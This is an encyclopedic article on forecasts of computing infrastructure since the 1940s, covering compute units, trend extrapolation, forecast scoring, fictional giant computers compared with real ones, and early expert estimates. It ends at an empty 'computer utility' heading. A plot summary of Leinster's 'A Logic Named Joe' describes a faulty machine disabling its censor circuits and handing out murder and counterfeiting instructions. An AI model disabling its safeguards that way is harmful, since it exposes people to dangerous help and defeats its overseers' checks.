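# Forecasts of computing infrastructure since the 1940s, and how accurate extrapolating compute trends has been

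## How computing capacity is measured and how a trend is extended

Forecasts of computing infrastructure predict the size and number of the machines and buildings that do the world's computing, and how fast their power will grow. Novelists, engineers and market analysts have made such forecasts since at least the 1940s, at first about single giant computers and lately about data centres for artificial intelligence. Many modern forecasts rely on trend extrapolation, which means fitting a growth rate to past data and assuming that the growth continues. A lot of money now depends on that assumption. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, put capital expenditure on AI (what companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) at close to $1 trillion a year.

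Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI considers it the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities, and attributes about two-thirds of language models' improvement in the decade to 2024 to increases in scale. Forecasting how much compute the largest training run of 2030 will use therefore helps predict what AI will be able to do then. Capabilities also depend on algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Some forecasters multiply training compute by algorithmic progress to get a single figure called effective compute.

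### Four quantities and their units

A forecast of "computing power" may be about the compute of one training run, the speed of one machine, the world's stock of chips or the electrical power of data centres. These grow at different rates, so a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

The compute of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. Some papers instead use the petaflop-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁰ FLOP.

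A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Many writers use "FLOPS" for this rate and "FLOPs" for a count of operations, and *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, traces tenfold errors to confusing the two. A speed figure is also incomplete without the number format, because chips usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

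Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), because the chips come from several makers and differ widely in speed. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. To convert a chip to H100e, Epoch divides its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Because the method uses only peak rates, it can miss gains in real work. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

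The size of the world's stock of AI compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which used Epoch AI's data, reported that large sites accounted for about 12 million H100e in July, or some 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. That implies a world total near 44 million, but chip sales have not grown nearly fast enough to triple the stock in half a year. The two totals were probably counted differently, so comparing them would not show how fast the stock grew.

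Data-centre capacity is the electrical power a facility can draw, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest AI sites approached 1 GW in November 2026, enough to power roughly a million American homes.

### From chips to training compute

One formula, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out, connects the machines to the training run:

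training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical range of 30–50% for large runs.

Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published enough detail to work through a real case. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, each of which sustained about 400 trillion FLOP/s, or 41% of its peak. The peak is therefore close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In round numbers:

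- 16,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 6 million seconds (about 70 days) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reported the same total, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The match does little to confirm the calculation, because the 70 days used here came from dividing Meta's total by the cluster's speed (67 days without rounding).

Another method is to count operations without considering the hardware. Language models are trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice that, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Llama 3 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion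 is again 3.8 × 10²⁵. This result is so close to Meta's total that Meta may well have calculated it this way.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method often requires a guess about utilisation. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, a 2020 model, it knew only that training took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, a chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Assuming 30% utilisation, it estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP; at 50%, the estimate would have been 1.7 times as high. Even when utilisation is measured, the figure depends on which operations are counted. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, cites a run on 6,144 Google chips with a utilisation of 57.8% counting every operation the hardware performed, and 46.2% counting only those the model strictly required, which excludes results that the chips recalculated to save memory.

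A training run's power draw can also be estimated from the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so Meta's 16,384 H100s drew up to 11.5 MW. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, for a total of about 22.5 MW.

A site's capacity can far exceed what any one run has used. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had an estimated 1.5 million H100e, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The largest training run with a public estimate as of mid-2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 2 could in principle repeat it in under ten days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) made a similar comparison for the largest site of late 2025, counting the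 runs it could do in a month. In practice, companies divide their chips among experiments, training and serving customers. Epoch AI also judged in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, where a frontier model is usually defined as one of the ten largest by training compute at the time of release. Because compute is divided in these ways, a forecast of the world's chips does not directly give the size of the largest training run.

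### Fitting a trend and extending it

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year grows exponentially. Plotted on an ordinary scale it crawls along the bottom of the graph and then shoots up. On a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100, it becomes a straight line. If the quantity starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years

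C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ, and so log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g.

The slope of the line, log₁₀ g, is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. To extrapolate, a forecaster takes the logarithm of each data point, fits a straight line to the results, reads the growth rate from the slope and extends the line to the date of interest.

OpenAI's computing fleet makes a small example. The company has disclosed its electrical power, and Epoch AI has estimated the matching computing capacity:

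| End of year | Power (GW) | log₁₀ of power | Capacity (H100e) | log₁₀ of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | −0.70 | 103,000 | 5.01 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | −0.22 | 386,000 | 5.59 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 0.28 | 1,700,000 | 6.23 |

The best-fitting lines have slopes of 0.49 and 0.61, which means power grew about 3.1x a year and computing capacity about 4.1x. The fleet's capacity grew faster than its power because newer chips do more operations per watt. Extended to the end of 2026, the lines reach about 5.8 GW and 6.7 million H100e. Three points are very little data for a forecast, and the calculation doesn't account for whether OpenAI could obtain the chips or the electricity.

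People often quote growth as a doubling time instead, the time a quantity takes to double. The conversion is

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ g, where log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over 3 years | Growth over 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41x | 24 months | 0.15 | 2.8x | 8x |
| 2.5x | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 16x | 244x |
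| 4x | 6 months | 0.60 | 64x | 4,096x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 125x | 15,625x |

Small errors in the growth rate compound when a trend is extended. Epoch AI has summarised the recent growth of training compute as 4–5x a year, which is equivalent to a doubling time of between 6 and 5.2 months. Over three years, compute grows 64-fold at the slower rate and 125-fold at the faster one, a difference of about two times. After six years, the difference is nearly four times.

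Training compute is the product of chip speed, the number of chips and the length of training, so its growth factor is the product of theirs. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each and found that chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and the length of training 1.53x. Multiplied together, these give about 3.6x a year, below the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly. It attributes the gap to models for which some of the figures are missing.

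A fitted growth rate usually comes with a confidence interval, which can understate the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* fitted a line to the chips sold each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Extrapolating from the two ends of that interval gives results that differ by a factor of 3.5 after three years and 12 after six. The interval also assumes that the growth rate was constant throughout. In October 2026, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measured the same sales from 2024 onwards, leaving out a surge in 2023, and found growth of 2.5x a year, which is outside the earlier interval. The choice of starting date mattered more than the scatter of the data points. Both rates describe quarterly chip sales. The total stock of chips is the running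 sum of those sales, so it would keep rising even if sales stopped growing.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters state errors in compute forecasts as factors, the ratio of the forecast to the outcome, or as orders of magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. Compute varies so widely that a plain difference between forecast and outcome is not very informative. A miss of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, is more than thirty times GPT-3's training compute but 2% of Grok 4's. An error of 2x is 0.3 orders of magnitude, and an error of 10x is one. On this measure, a forecast of half the true value is as wrong as a forecast of double.

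The "true" values used to check forecasts also contain errors. Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute as confident (within 3x), likely (within 10x) or speculative (within 31x), each with 90% confidence. Its figure for GPT-4 is speculative because OpenAI never published the details. The real number could plausibly lie between 6 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so nobody can tell whether a forecast that differs from the central estimate by 2x was accurate. The same problem affects retrodiction, which tests a method by using only older data to "predict" values already known.

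Readers can score a forecast only if it specifies a quantity and a date. "Computers will become far more powerful" specifies neither, so no outcome could prove it wrong. Epoch AI extrapolated that around 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Readers can check this forecast if they use Epoch AI's definition of "notable" and count only models whose compute can be estimated.

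A forecast also needs a range. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, but that figure alone does not establish whether 3 million would count as a miss. A prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, defines a miss in advance. Testing whether a forecaster's 90% intervals are well calibrated requires many forecasts, because about nine in ten of the intervals should contain the true value.

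Forecasts without ranges can still be compared by how close each comes to the outcome. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) defend a forecast by their firm, SemiAnalysis, that 43 GW of data centres will be added in 2027, against the investor Brad Gerstner's guess of about 25 GW. If error is measured as a ratio, the midpoint between the two is the square root of 43 × 25, or about 33 GW. A total below that will favour Gerstner, provided both sides agree on when a data centre counts as built.

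Scenarios need to be treated separately from forecasts because they describe what would follow from stated assumptions, not what is likely. For example, Epoch AI calculated that a network of American data centres drawing 2 to 45 GW would support training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, assuming fast enough connections between the sites. The calculation may still be correct if no company ever builds such a network.

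## Computing facilities in science fiction, 1909 to 1968

Science-fiction writers described giant computing facilities before anyone had a computing trend to extrapolate. Most of their stories don't give a date for such a machine, so nobody can score them as strict forecasts. But the writers were often specific about the machine's size, location and owner, and about how people put questions to it. Readers can compare those details with what governments and companies later built.

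### The imagined machines

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes a worldwide Machine that feeds, houses and connects people who live underground. Each person has a room with buttons for food, music and literature, and a glowing plate that shows the faces of callers. Wires run under the seas, a Central Committee is in charge, and everything depends on one power station in France. Forster gave no overall dimensions for the Machine. It does little that resembles calculation and is closer to a communications network than to a computer.

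*A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) came much nearer to describing a modern computer network. The story appeared in March 1946, a month after the US Army unveiled ENIAC, an early electronic computer with about 18,000 vacuum tubes. Families in the story own a "logic", a set with keys and a screen that connects to a "tank", a big building full of recorded facts and broadcasts with links to all the other tanks in the country. A private firm, the Logics Company, maintains the sets, and a restaurant has a coin-operated one. People type questions in ordinary English and read the answers. Censor circuits block dangerous requests until a faulty logic named Joe disables them, and people start receiving instructions for murder and counterfeiting. The technicians dare not shut down the tank because it has done the computing for every business office for years.

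In Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), EPICAC XIV, the computer that plans the American economy, fills 31 chambers of Carlsbad Caverns in New Mexico. An official showing foreign visitors round says that the smallest chamber has enough wire to reach the Moon four times, about 1.5 million kilometres, and that the whole machine has more vacuum tubes than New York State had before the Second World War. The government owns it, and an army major on guard says it is worth $9 billion. Engineers extended it through the caverns from EPICAC I, which had planned a war. It now decides how many refrigerators and door knobs the country will make and how many engineers it needs. Operators punch in questions and read the answers off a tape, so the machine does not answer when a visiting shah asks it a riddle aloud.

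Isaac Asimov changed the size of his fictional computer, Multivac, from story to story. It first appeared in "Question", a two-page story in the March 1955 issue of the magazine *Computers and Automation*. Ptak (2011) describes this Multivac as having a billion tubes, two billion relays, and corridors where technicians can sit and drink coffee. In "Franchise", also from 1955, it is half a mile long and three storeys high, with about fifty staff inside at any hour, according to the summary on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki. Those figures are hearsay even within the story, because the main character, whose answers help Multivac settle the American presidential election of 2008, never sees the machine and communicates with it through equipment in a hospital.

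Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) describes the Multivac of 2061 as having "miles and miles of face" in underground chambers. It has worked out how to run the whole Earth on sunlight collected by a mile-wide station in orbit. Its successors grow for a thousand years, until each planet has one that covers a hundred square miles. Miniaturisation comes only after that, when molecular valves replace transistors. Even the largest of these computers could then fit in half the volume of a spaceship, so a family can have a computer on board.

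The film *Forbidden Planet* (1956) has an even larger machine. An extinct people, the Krell, left behind an underground cube 20 miles on each side, with 9,200 thermonuclear reactors. If each reactor produced 1 GW, as a large reactor does today, the total would be more than twice the world's current average electricity output. The machine turns its users' thoughts into matter, so it is at least as much a power plant as a computer.

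Two novels from 1966 emphasize what a computer controls more than its physical size. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, the Lunar Authority, which runs the Moon as a penal colony, keeps adding hardware to one computer. Heinlein measured its size in components, giving it over 15 billion artificial neurons, one and a half times his figure for the human brain. The computer, nicknamed Mike, becomes conscious, and its friends talk to it by telephone. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles is inside the Rocky Mountains, where nobody can switch it off. It joins forces with Guardian, its Soviet counterpart. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 fits aboard a spaceship, although its memory fills a compartment large enough for an astronaut to float into.

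### Comparison with SAGE and Colossus 2

The closest real counterpart in the 1950s was the US Air Force's air-defence network, SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). From 1958 the Air Force ran about two dozen IBM installations, mostly in windowless concrete blockhouses. Each installation had two computers, one of them a backup, with about 60,000 vacuum tubes between them. It weighed about 250 tons, covered half an acre and drew up to 3 MW. Radar stations sent in data over telephone lines, and operators picked out aircraft on their screens with light guns. Huge state-owned computers with remote inputs were under construction when Asimov wrote "Franchise" and in daily use when Heinlein and Jones published their novels.

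The present-day comparison is with Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at about 1.1 million H100e, with a capital cost of $35.8 billion and 946 MW of power capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling. Another estimate is 1.5 million H100e, but Epoch AI's November comparison with Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia fits the lower figure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave Horinger 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and its *Huawei Horinger* put the site at 81,000 H100e, which implies between 1.1 and 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

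Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2 second, behind Anthropic and Amazon's shared site in New Carlisle, which had 1,037 MW. The gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty, because Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For scale, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

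| Facility | Place, size and power | Number | Owner | Means of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Machine (Forster, 1909) | Worldwide and underground; one power station in France | One | Central Committee | Buttons and picture plates in every room |
| Tanks (Leinster, 1946) | Big buildings across the US | Many, linked | A private company | Home sets with keys and a screen; plain English |
| EPICAC XIV (Vonnegut, 1952) | 31 chambers of Carlsbad Caverns; $9 billion | One | US government | Punched questions, answers on tape |
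| Multivac (Asimov, 1955–56) | Half a mile long and three storeys high in "Franchise"; miles of panels underground in "The Last Question" | One | The state, by implication | Staff inside it; remote equipment in "Franchise" |
| Krell machine (*Forbidden Planet*, 1956) | Underground cube, 20 miles a side; 9,200 reactors | One | The Krell | Thought |
| Mike (Heinlein, 1966) | Beneath the Moon's surface; over 15 billion artificial neurons | One, which directs lesser computers | Lunar Authority | Speech, by telephone |
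| Colossus (Jones, 1966) | Inside the Rocky Mountains | One, and a Soviet rival | US government | Teleprinter, later speech |
| SAGE (from 1958) | Half an acre, 250 tons and up to 3 MW per installation | About two dozen | US Air Force | Consoles with light guns; radar data by telephone line |
| Colossus 2 (late 2026) | Memphis; 946 MW of IT power; $35.8 billion | One of several rival sites | SpaceXAI | The internet |

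By rough estimate, some of the fictional machines were on the same scale as the real ones. A SAGE installation used about 50 watts per tube, including its cooling and other equipment, and ENIAC used about 9. At those rates, a Multivac with a billion tubes would draw between 9 and 50 GW, roughly 10 to 50 times the IT power of Colossus 2. EPICAC XIV's tube count has to be estimated from the number of radios in New York State, which had about 3.7 million households in 1940. If each household owned one radio with six tubes, EPICAC XIV has more than 22 million tubes and would draw at least 0.2 to 1.1 GW, a range that includes Colossus 2. Vonnegut's price of $9 billion is also of the right order of magnitude. If he meant 1952 dollars, it is about $110 billion in 2026 money, three times the cost of Colossus 2.

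Real machines, however, became far faster than the imagined ones. A SAGE computer performed about 75,000 instructions a second, and Colossus 2 has a peak rate of 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. The two kinds of operation aren't equivalent, but the difference between them is small compared with a ratio of more than 10¹⁶. The electrical power of the largest site rose only about 300-fold over the same period, so almost all the growth in speed came from smaller, faster and more efficient components. A single H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, 80 times the number of tubes Multivac had in "Question".

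Asimov and Vonnegut extrapolated crudely from the computers they knew, assuming that a more powerful computer would need more parts and that each part would stay about the same size. The first assumption has held up, but the second failed within a few years, as transistors replaced tubes and then shrank.

### What the writers got right and wrong

Remote access was the writers' most accurate prediction. Leinster's families, the voter in "Franchise" and Mike's friends all use a computer in another place, as users of AI services do now. Leinster and Heinlein also expected people to use ordinary language, which computers handled badly for most of the following fifty years. Engineers in the 1960s were also proposing remote access, through "computer utilities" that would sell computing over wires as power companies sell electricity.

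Most of the stories have one supreme machine, or one per government. Leinster, with his many linked tanks, was the exception. Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that a computer's power rises with the square of its price, gave some economic support at the time for concentrating computing in one large machine. Today's largest sites have close rivals. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and several owners have held it. All the large sites together accounted for only about a quarter of the world's AI compute in mid-2026.

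Leinster was also alone in giving the system to a private company. State ownership was a reasonable guess in the years of SAGE, when the American military paid for the largest computers, but it was wrong for the AI sites of the 2020s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance had grown rapidly while the share held by governments and universities shrank. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, which shares it with Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor.

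Science fiction's worst miss was failing to predict small, cheap computers. SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* concludes that writers who learned of computers from ENIAC mostly did not foresee the microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip. John Wyndham's *The Outward Urge* (1959) still has programs on punched cards in 2044. A 1959 story by Howard Fast includes a computer in a six-inch cube, but the point of the story is that no foreseeable human technology could make one. The encyclopedia does call Leinster's story startlingly prophetic, because its logics anticipate both the desktop computer and the internet.

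In 1990 the half-mile computer looked plainly wrong, because millions of people had a computer on a desk and even a Cray supercomputer fitted in one room. By 2026 companies were building single sites with more electrical capacity than San Diego uses on average, and a computer that fills a chain of caverns no longer seemed absurd. The writers were still wrong about the reason for the size. Their computers were huge because the parts were large, whereas Colossus 2 is huge because its owner put hundreds of thousands of small processors in one place. Cheap small computers and giant facilities now exist together, but hardly any story of the period has both.

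A story that gives a date can be judged more firmly. Asimov set "Franchise" in 2008, when the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Roadrunner, drew about 2.4 MW and took up about 6,000 square feet. Internet companies already had larger buildings full of ordinary servers, but nothing that resembled a single machine half a mile long. The story was wrong about size for 2008, and it looks more accurate now only because readers compare it with facilities that exist almost two decades later.

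### Are stories forecasts?

One objection is that the writers weren't forecasting. Forster was writing a warning and Vonnegut a satire, and a satirist can invent a computer that fills a national landmark without expecting anyone to build it. Asimov denied having any powers of prophecy, according to Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future*. He liked to mention his story "Everest", which predicted that nobody would ever climb the mountain but was published after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it in 1953.

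Selection is a more serious problem. Magazines printed thousands of science-fiction stories in these decades, so some were bound to resemble the future, and readers remember Leinster's because it did. Its accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of how well science-fiction writers predict. Recurring ideas are safer evidence because they weren't picked for being right. Many stories feature a single supreme machine under state control, for example, and nobody remembers them for getting that right. These ideas show what writers of the time found plausible, which is weaker than a forecast.

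A better reply is to set the fiction aside and score every serious prediction by a fixed set of writers. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reported an attempt to do this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future and warned against choosing those who were famous for being right. Karnofsky chose Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. They were famous for their stories, so the choice didn't depend on how their non-fiction predictions had turned out.

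Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a small research firm, led the work, which took about eight weeks. They collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and extracted predictions by pattern-matching and by hand. Contractors helped grade each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The graders also recorded whether it concerned technology alone or technology's effects on the economy or culture, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already common knowledge) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally assumed the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

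Karnofsky's main results cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The hit rate is the number correct divided by the number correct or incorrect, which leaves out the ambiguous ones:

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% (23 of 52) | 47% (129 of 277) | 32% (19 of 60) |
| Technology only | 73% (11 of 15) | 51% (85 of 167) | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 48% (10 of 21) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6% (1 of 17) |
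| Technology, difficulty 4 or 5, and dated | 83% (5 of 6) | 55% (6 of 11) | 0% (0 of 1) |

Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's bad. A hit rate near 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when the writer made it, because it is usually easier to reach that rate by guessing coin tosses than by predicting specific inventions fifty years ahead. The difficulty ratings are meant to account for this, but they are guesses by people who know what happened. Arb lowered the difficulty rating of one of Clarke's predictions while Karnofsky was writing, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

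Asimov made eight ambiguous technology predictions besides the 15 clear ones. Counting the ambiguous ones as misses would cut his hit rate in that row from 73% to 48%. The bottom row of the table has too few predictions to rank the three men.

Luu, a software engineer who writes about technology, did a separate review and also tried to avoid hand-picking, by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He judged their record poor and criticised Karnofsky's analysis. The two reviews covered different people and used different graders, so the disagreement may be as much about what counts as a correct prediction as about how accurate the predictions were.

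The Big Three scores don't cover computing separately, because the study's categories distinguish technology from economics and culture but don't divide technology further. The published examples closest to computing concern access, as the successes in fiction did. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. The same year, Clarke expected that in perhaps fifty years people would conduct business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. Both predictions count as correct. In his 1964 essay, Asimov also expected "much miniaturized" computers to serve as the brains of robots by 2014, although in 1955 he had made Multivac half a mile long.

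## Expert forecasts of a few large shared computers, 1946 to the 1970s

Scientists who worked on the first electronic computers expected a country to need very few of them. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and the director of Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), was planning a single machine for the whole country. By the 1960s engineers expected computers to have millions of users, who would still share a few large machines over telephone lines, much as they share a power station.

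### How many computers a country would need

Darwin's machine was the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). Alan Turing designed it and estimated its cost at £11,200. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, write that Turing's employers expected it to meet the computing needs of "the whole country". In February 1946 the mathematician Max Newman asked the Royal Society to fund a computer at Manchester University. Darwin advised against the grant because he thought ACE would be enough for the country, according to the Computer Conservation Society's *Computer Resurrection* (2009). The other adviser, the physicist Douglas Hartree, supported it, and Newman got the money.

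The forecast failed before NPL had a working machine. *The ACE, the 'British National Computer'* (Lavington, 1980) describes how the Post Office withdrew from building ACE because its engineers were busy restoring the telephone network, and groups at Manchester and Cambridge turned down contracts to help. Manchester's computer ran its first program in June 1948 and Cambridge's in May 1949. NPL's smaller Pilot ACE followed in May 1950, and English Electric then sold about 30 copies of a production version.

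Hartree also made a low estimate. In 1950, according to the LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree*, he listed the machines at Cambridge, Manchester and NPL and added, "I suppose there ought to be one in Scotland, but that's about all." He did think computers were important. In 1946 he had compared their likely influence on civilisation with that of nuclear power, and he later helped the catering company J. Lyons start work on LEO, an early business computer.

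People often quote a similar remark by Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I calculator, though the number of computers varies from two to a dozen. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents confirming that Aiken once said one or two computers would be enough. But Aiken was talking about one special kind of use, not all the country's possible uses of computers.

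The most famous estimate has no known source. Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) found no speech or document to support it. Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, reported in *Our Daily Bleg* that the earliest record he knew of was a 1981 book of mistaken predictions.

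IBM thinks the line is a garbled version of something Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., said to shareholders on 28 April 1953, according to a list of IBM questions and answers copied on the website Ardent Tool. He was describing the IBM 701, a scientific computer that IBM had offered to about 20 organisations while it was still a plan on paper. IBM expected five orders from the sales trip and got 18, so the real forecast was about one product and one trip, and it was too low by a factor of 3.6. The online history History of Computer Communications reports that IBM doubled the 701's rent before the launch and customers still took it.

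IBM made a larger error with its next machine, the cheaper 650. IBM forecast sales of 50, according to the Computer History Museum, but built nearly 2,000, about 40 times as many. Unlike the "five computers" line, the estimate of 50 was a real business forecast.

### Why the estimates were so low

The early forecasters thought of a computer as a replacement for people doing scientific calculations by hand. Those people were themselves called computers, and Copeland and Proudfoot put their number in the many thousands before electronic machines arrived. Hartree told the *Daily Telegraph* in 1946 that ACE would make this kind of work 1,000 times faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a country employed 5,000 human computers:

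5,000 people ÷ 1,000 people's work per machine = 5 machines

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that people would do the same amount of calculation even as the price fell sharply. In 1953 the American computing specialist Herbert Grosch put the cost of a multiplication at about four cents on a desk calculator. A large computer could do 25 for one cent, making each one 100 times cheaper. At that price, people could afford calculations that nobody had attempted before. Hartree knew about some of this unmet demand, and said in his 1946 inaugural lecture at Cambridge that economic, medical and social problems were waiting to be studied because they needed too much computing.

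The estimates also left out office work. Sorting records, printing bills and calculating wages need little mathematics but occupy far more people than physics does. Aiken still doubted in 1956 that one design could serve both science and office work. He said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one for a department store's bills. Turing had shown twenty years earlier that a single machine could carry out any procedure a clerk could follow by rote. Aiken was therefore mistaken about what computers were for, and extrapolating trends in their speed or price would not have corrected him.

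Experts soon became more optimistic. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises a 2004 study in which Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho read forecasts published between the mid-1940s and 1964. They concluded that experts missed the importance of computers only before 1950. Expectations in the 1950s were wildly optimistic, but sales grew so fast that many of them came true. IBM's forecast for the 650 is an exception, since the company announced that machine in 1953.

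Forecasts could also be far too optimistic about speed. In *Computers—the Machines We Think With*, Halacy (1962) wrote that the capacity and speed of computers had risen more than fiftyfold since 1953, and that people expected another thousandfold rise within two years. The first rise works out to about 1.5x a year and the second to about 32x. In 1964 the fastest computer, Control Data's 6600, was only about three times as fast as IBM's Stretch of 1961. Extending the old trend would have predicted a rise of 2.4x over two years, which is much closer.

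### Grosch's law

Even after forecasters accepted that demand would be large, they had an economic reason to expect a small number of machines. Grosch proposed in 1953 that a calculation becomes ten times cheaper only when the computer is a hundred times faster. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reprints his wording. In symbols, the cost of one operation falls with the square root of speed:

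cost per operation ∝ 1 ÷ √speed

The price of running the machine for an hour is the cost per operation multiplied by the number of operations it does, so

price ∝ speed ÷ √speed = √speed, and therefore speed ∝ price².

A machine that costs twice as much is four times as fast. To see what this meant for a buyer, suppose that $1 million buys a computer that does 10,000 operations a second, and that an organisation has $10 million to spend:

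| Machines bought | Price of each | Speed of each (operations/s) | Total speed (operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | $2 million | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | $5 million | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | $10 million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Splitting a fixed budget among n machines gives only 1/n of the combined computing power that the same money would buy in one machine. If that relationship held at every size, ten universities would do best to buy one computer together and connect to it by telephone, as long as the lines cost less than the universities saved by sharing.

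The evidence for Grosch's law was weaker than its fame suggests. Kenneth Knight tested the law in the 1960s on computers introduced between 1944 and 1967. He estimated each machine's performance from about 30 characteristics, such as how long it took to add two numbers, and compared this with how many seconds of use a dollar bought. His combined model came close to Grosch's square-root rule, but it assumed the same relationship between size and cost in every year. In an analysis on the Shape of Code blog, models fitted to individual years did not come close to the rule. Later researchers criticised the regression methods that other studies had used to confirm the law.

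Prices were another problem for these tests, because most customers rented their computers. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) says that Knight gave no source for his cost figures and suggests that manufacturers could have been very flexible about what they charged. Grosch later said he had meant the law as a way to price computing services. If manufacturers set rents with such a rule in mind, the data would have matched the law whatever the machines cost to build.

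### The computer utility

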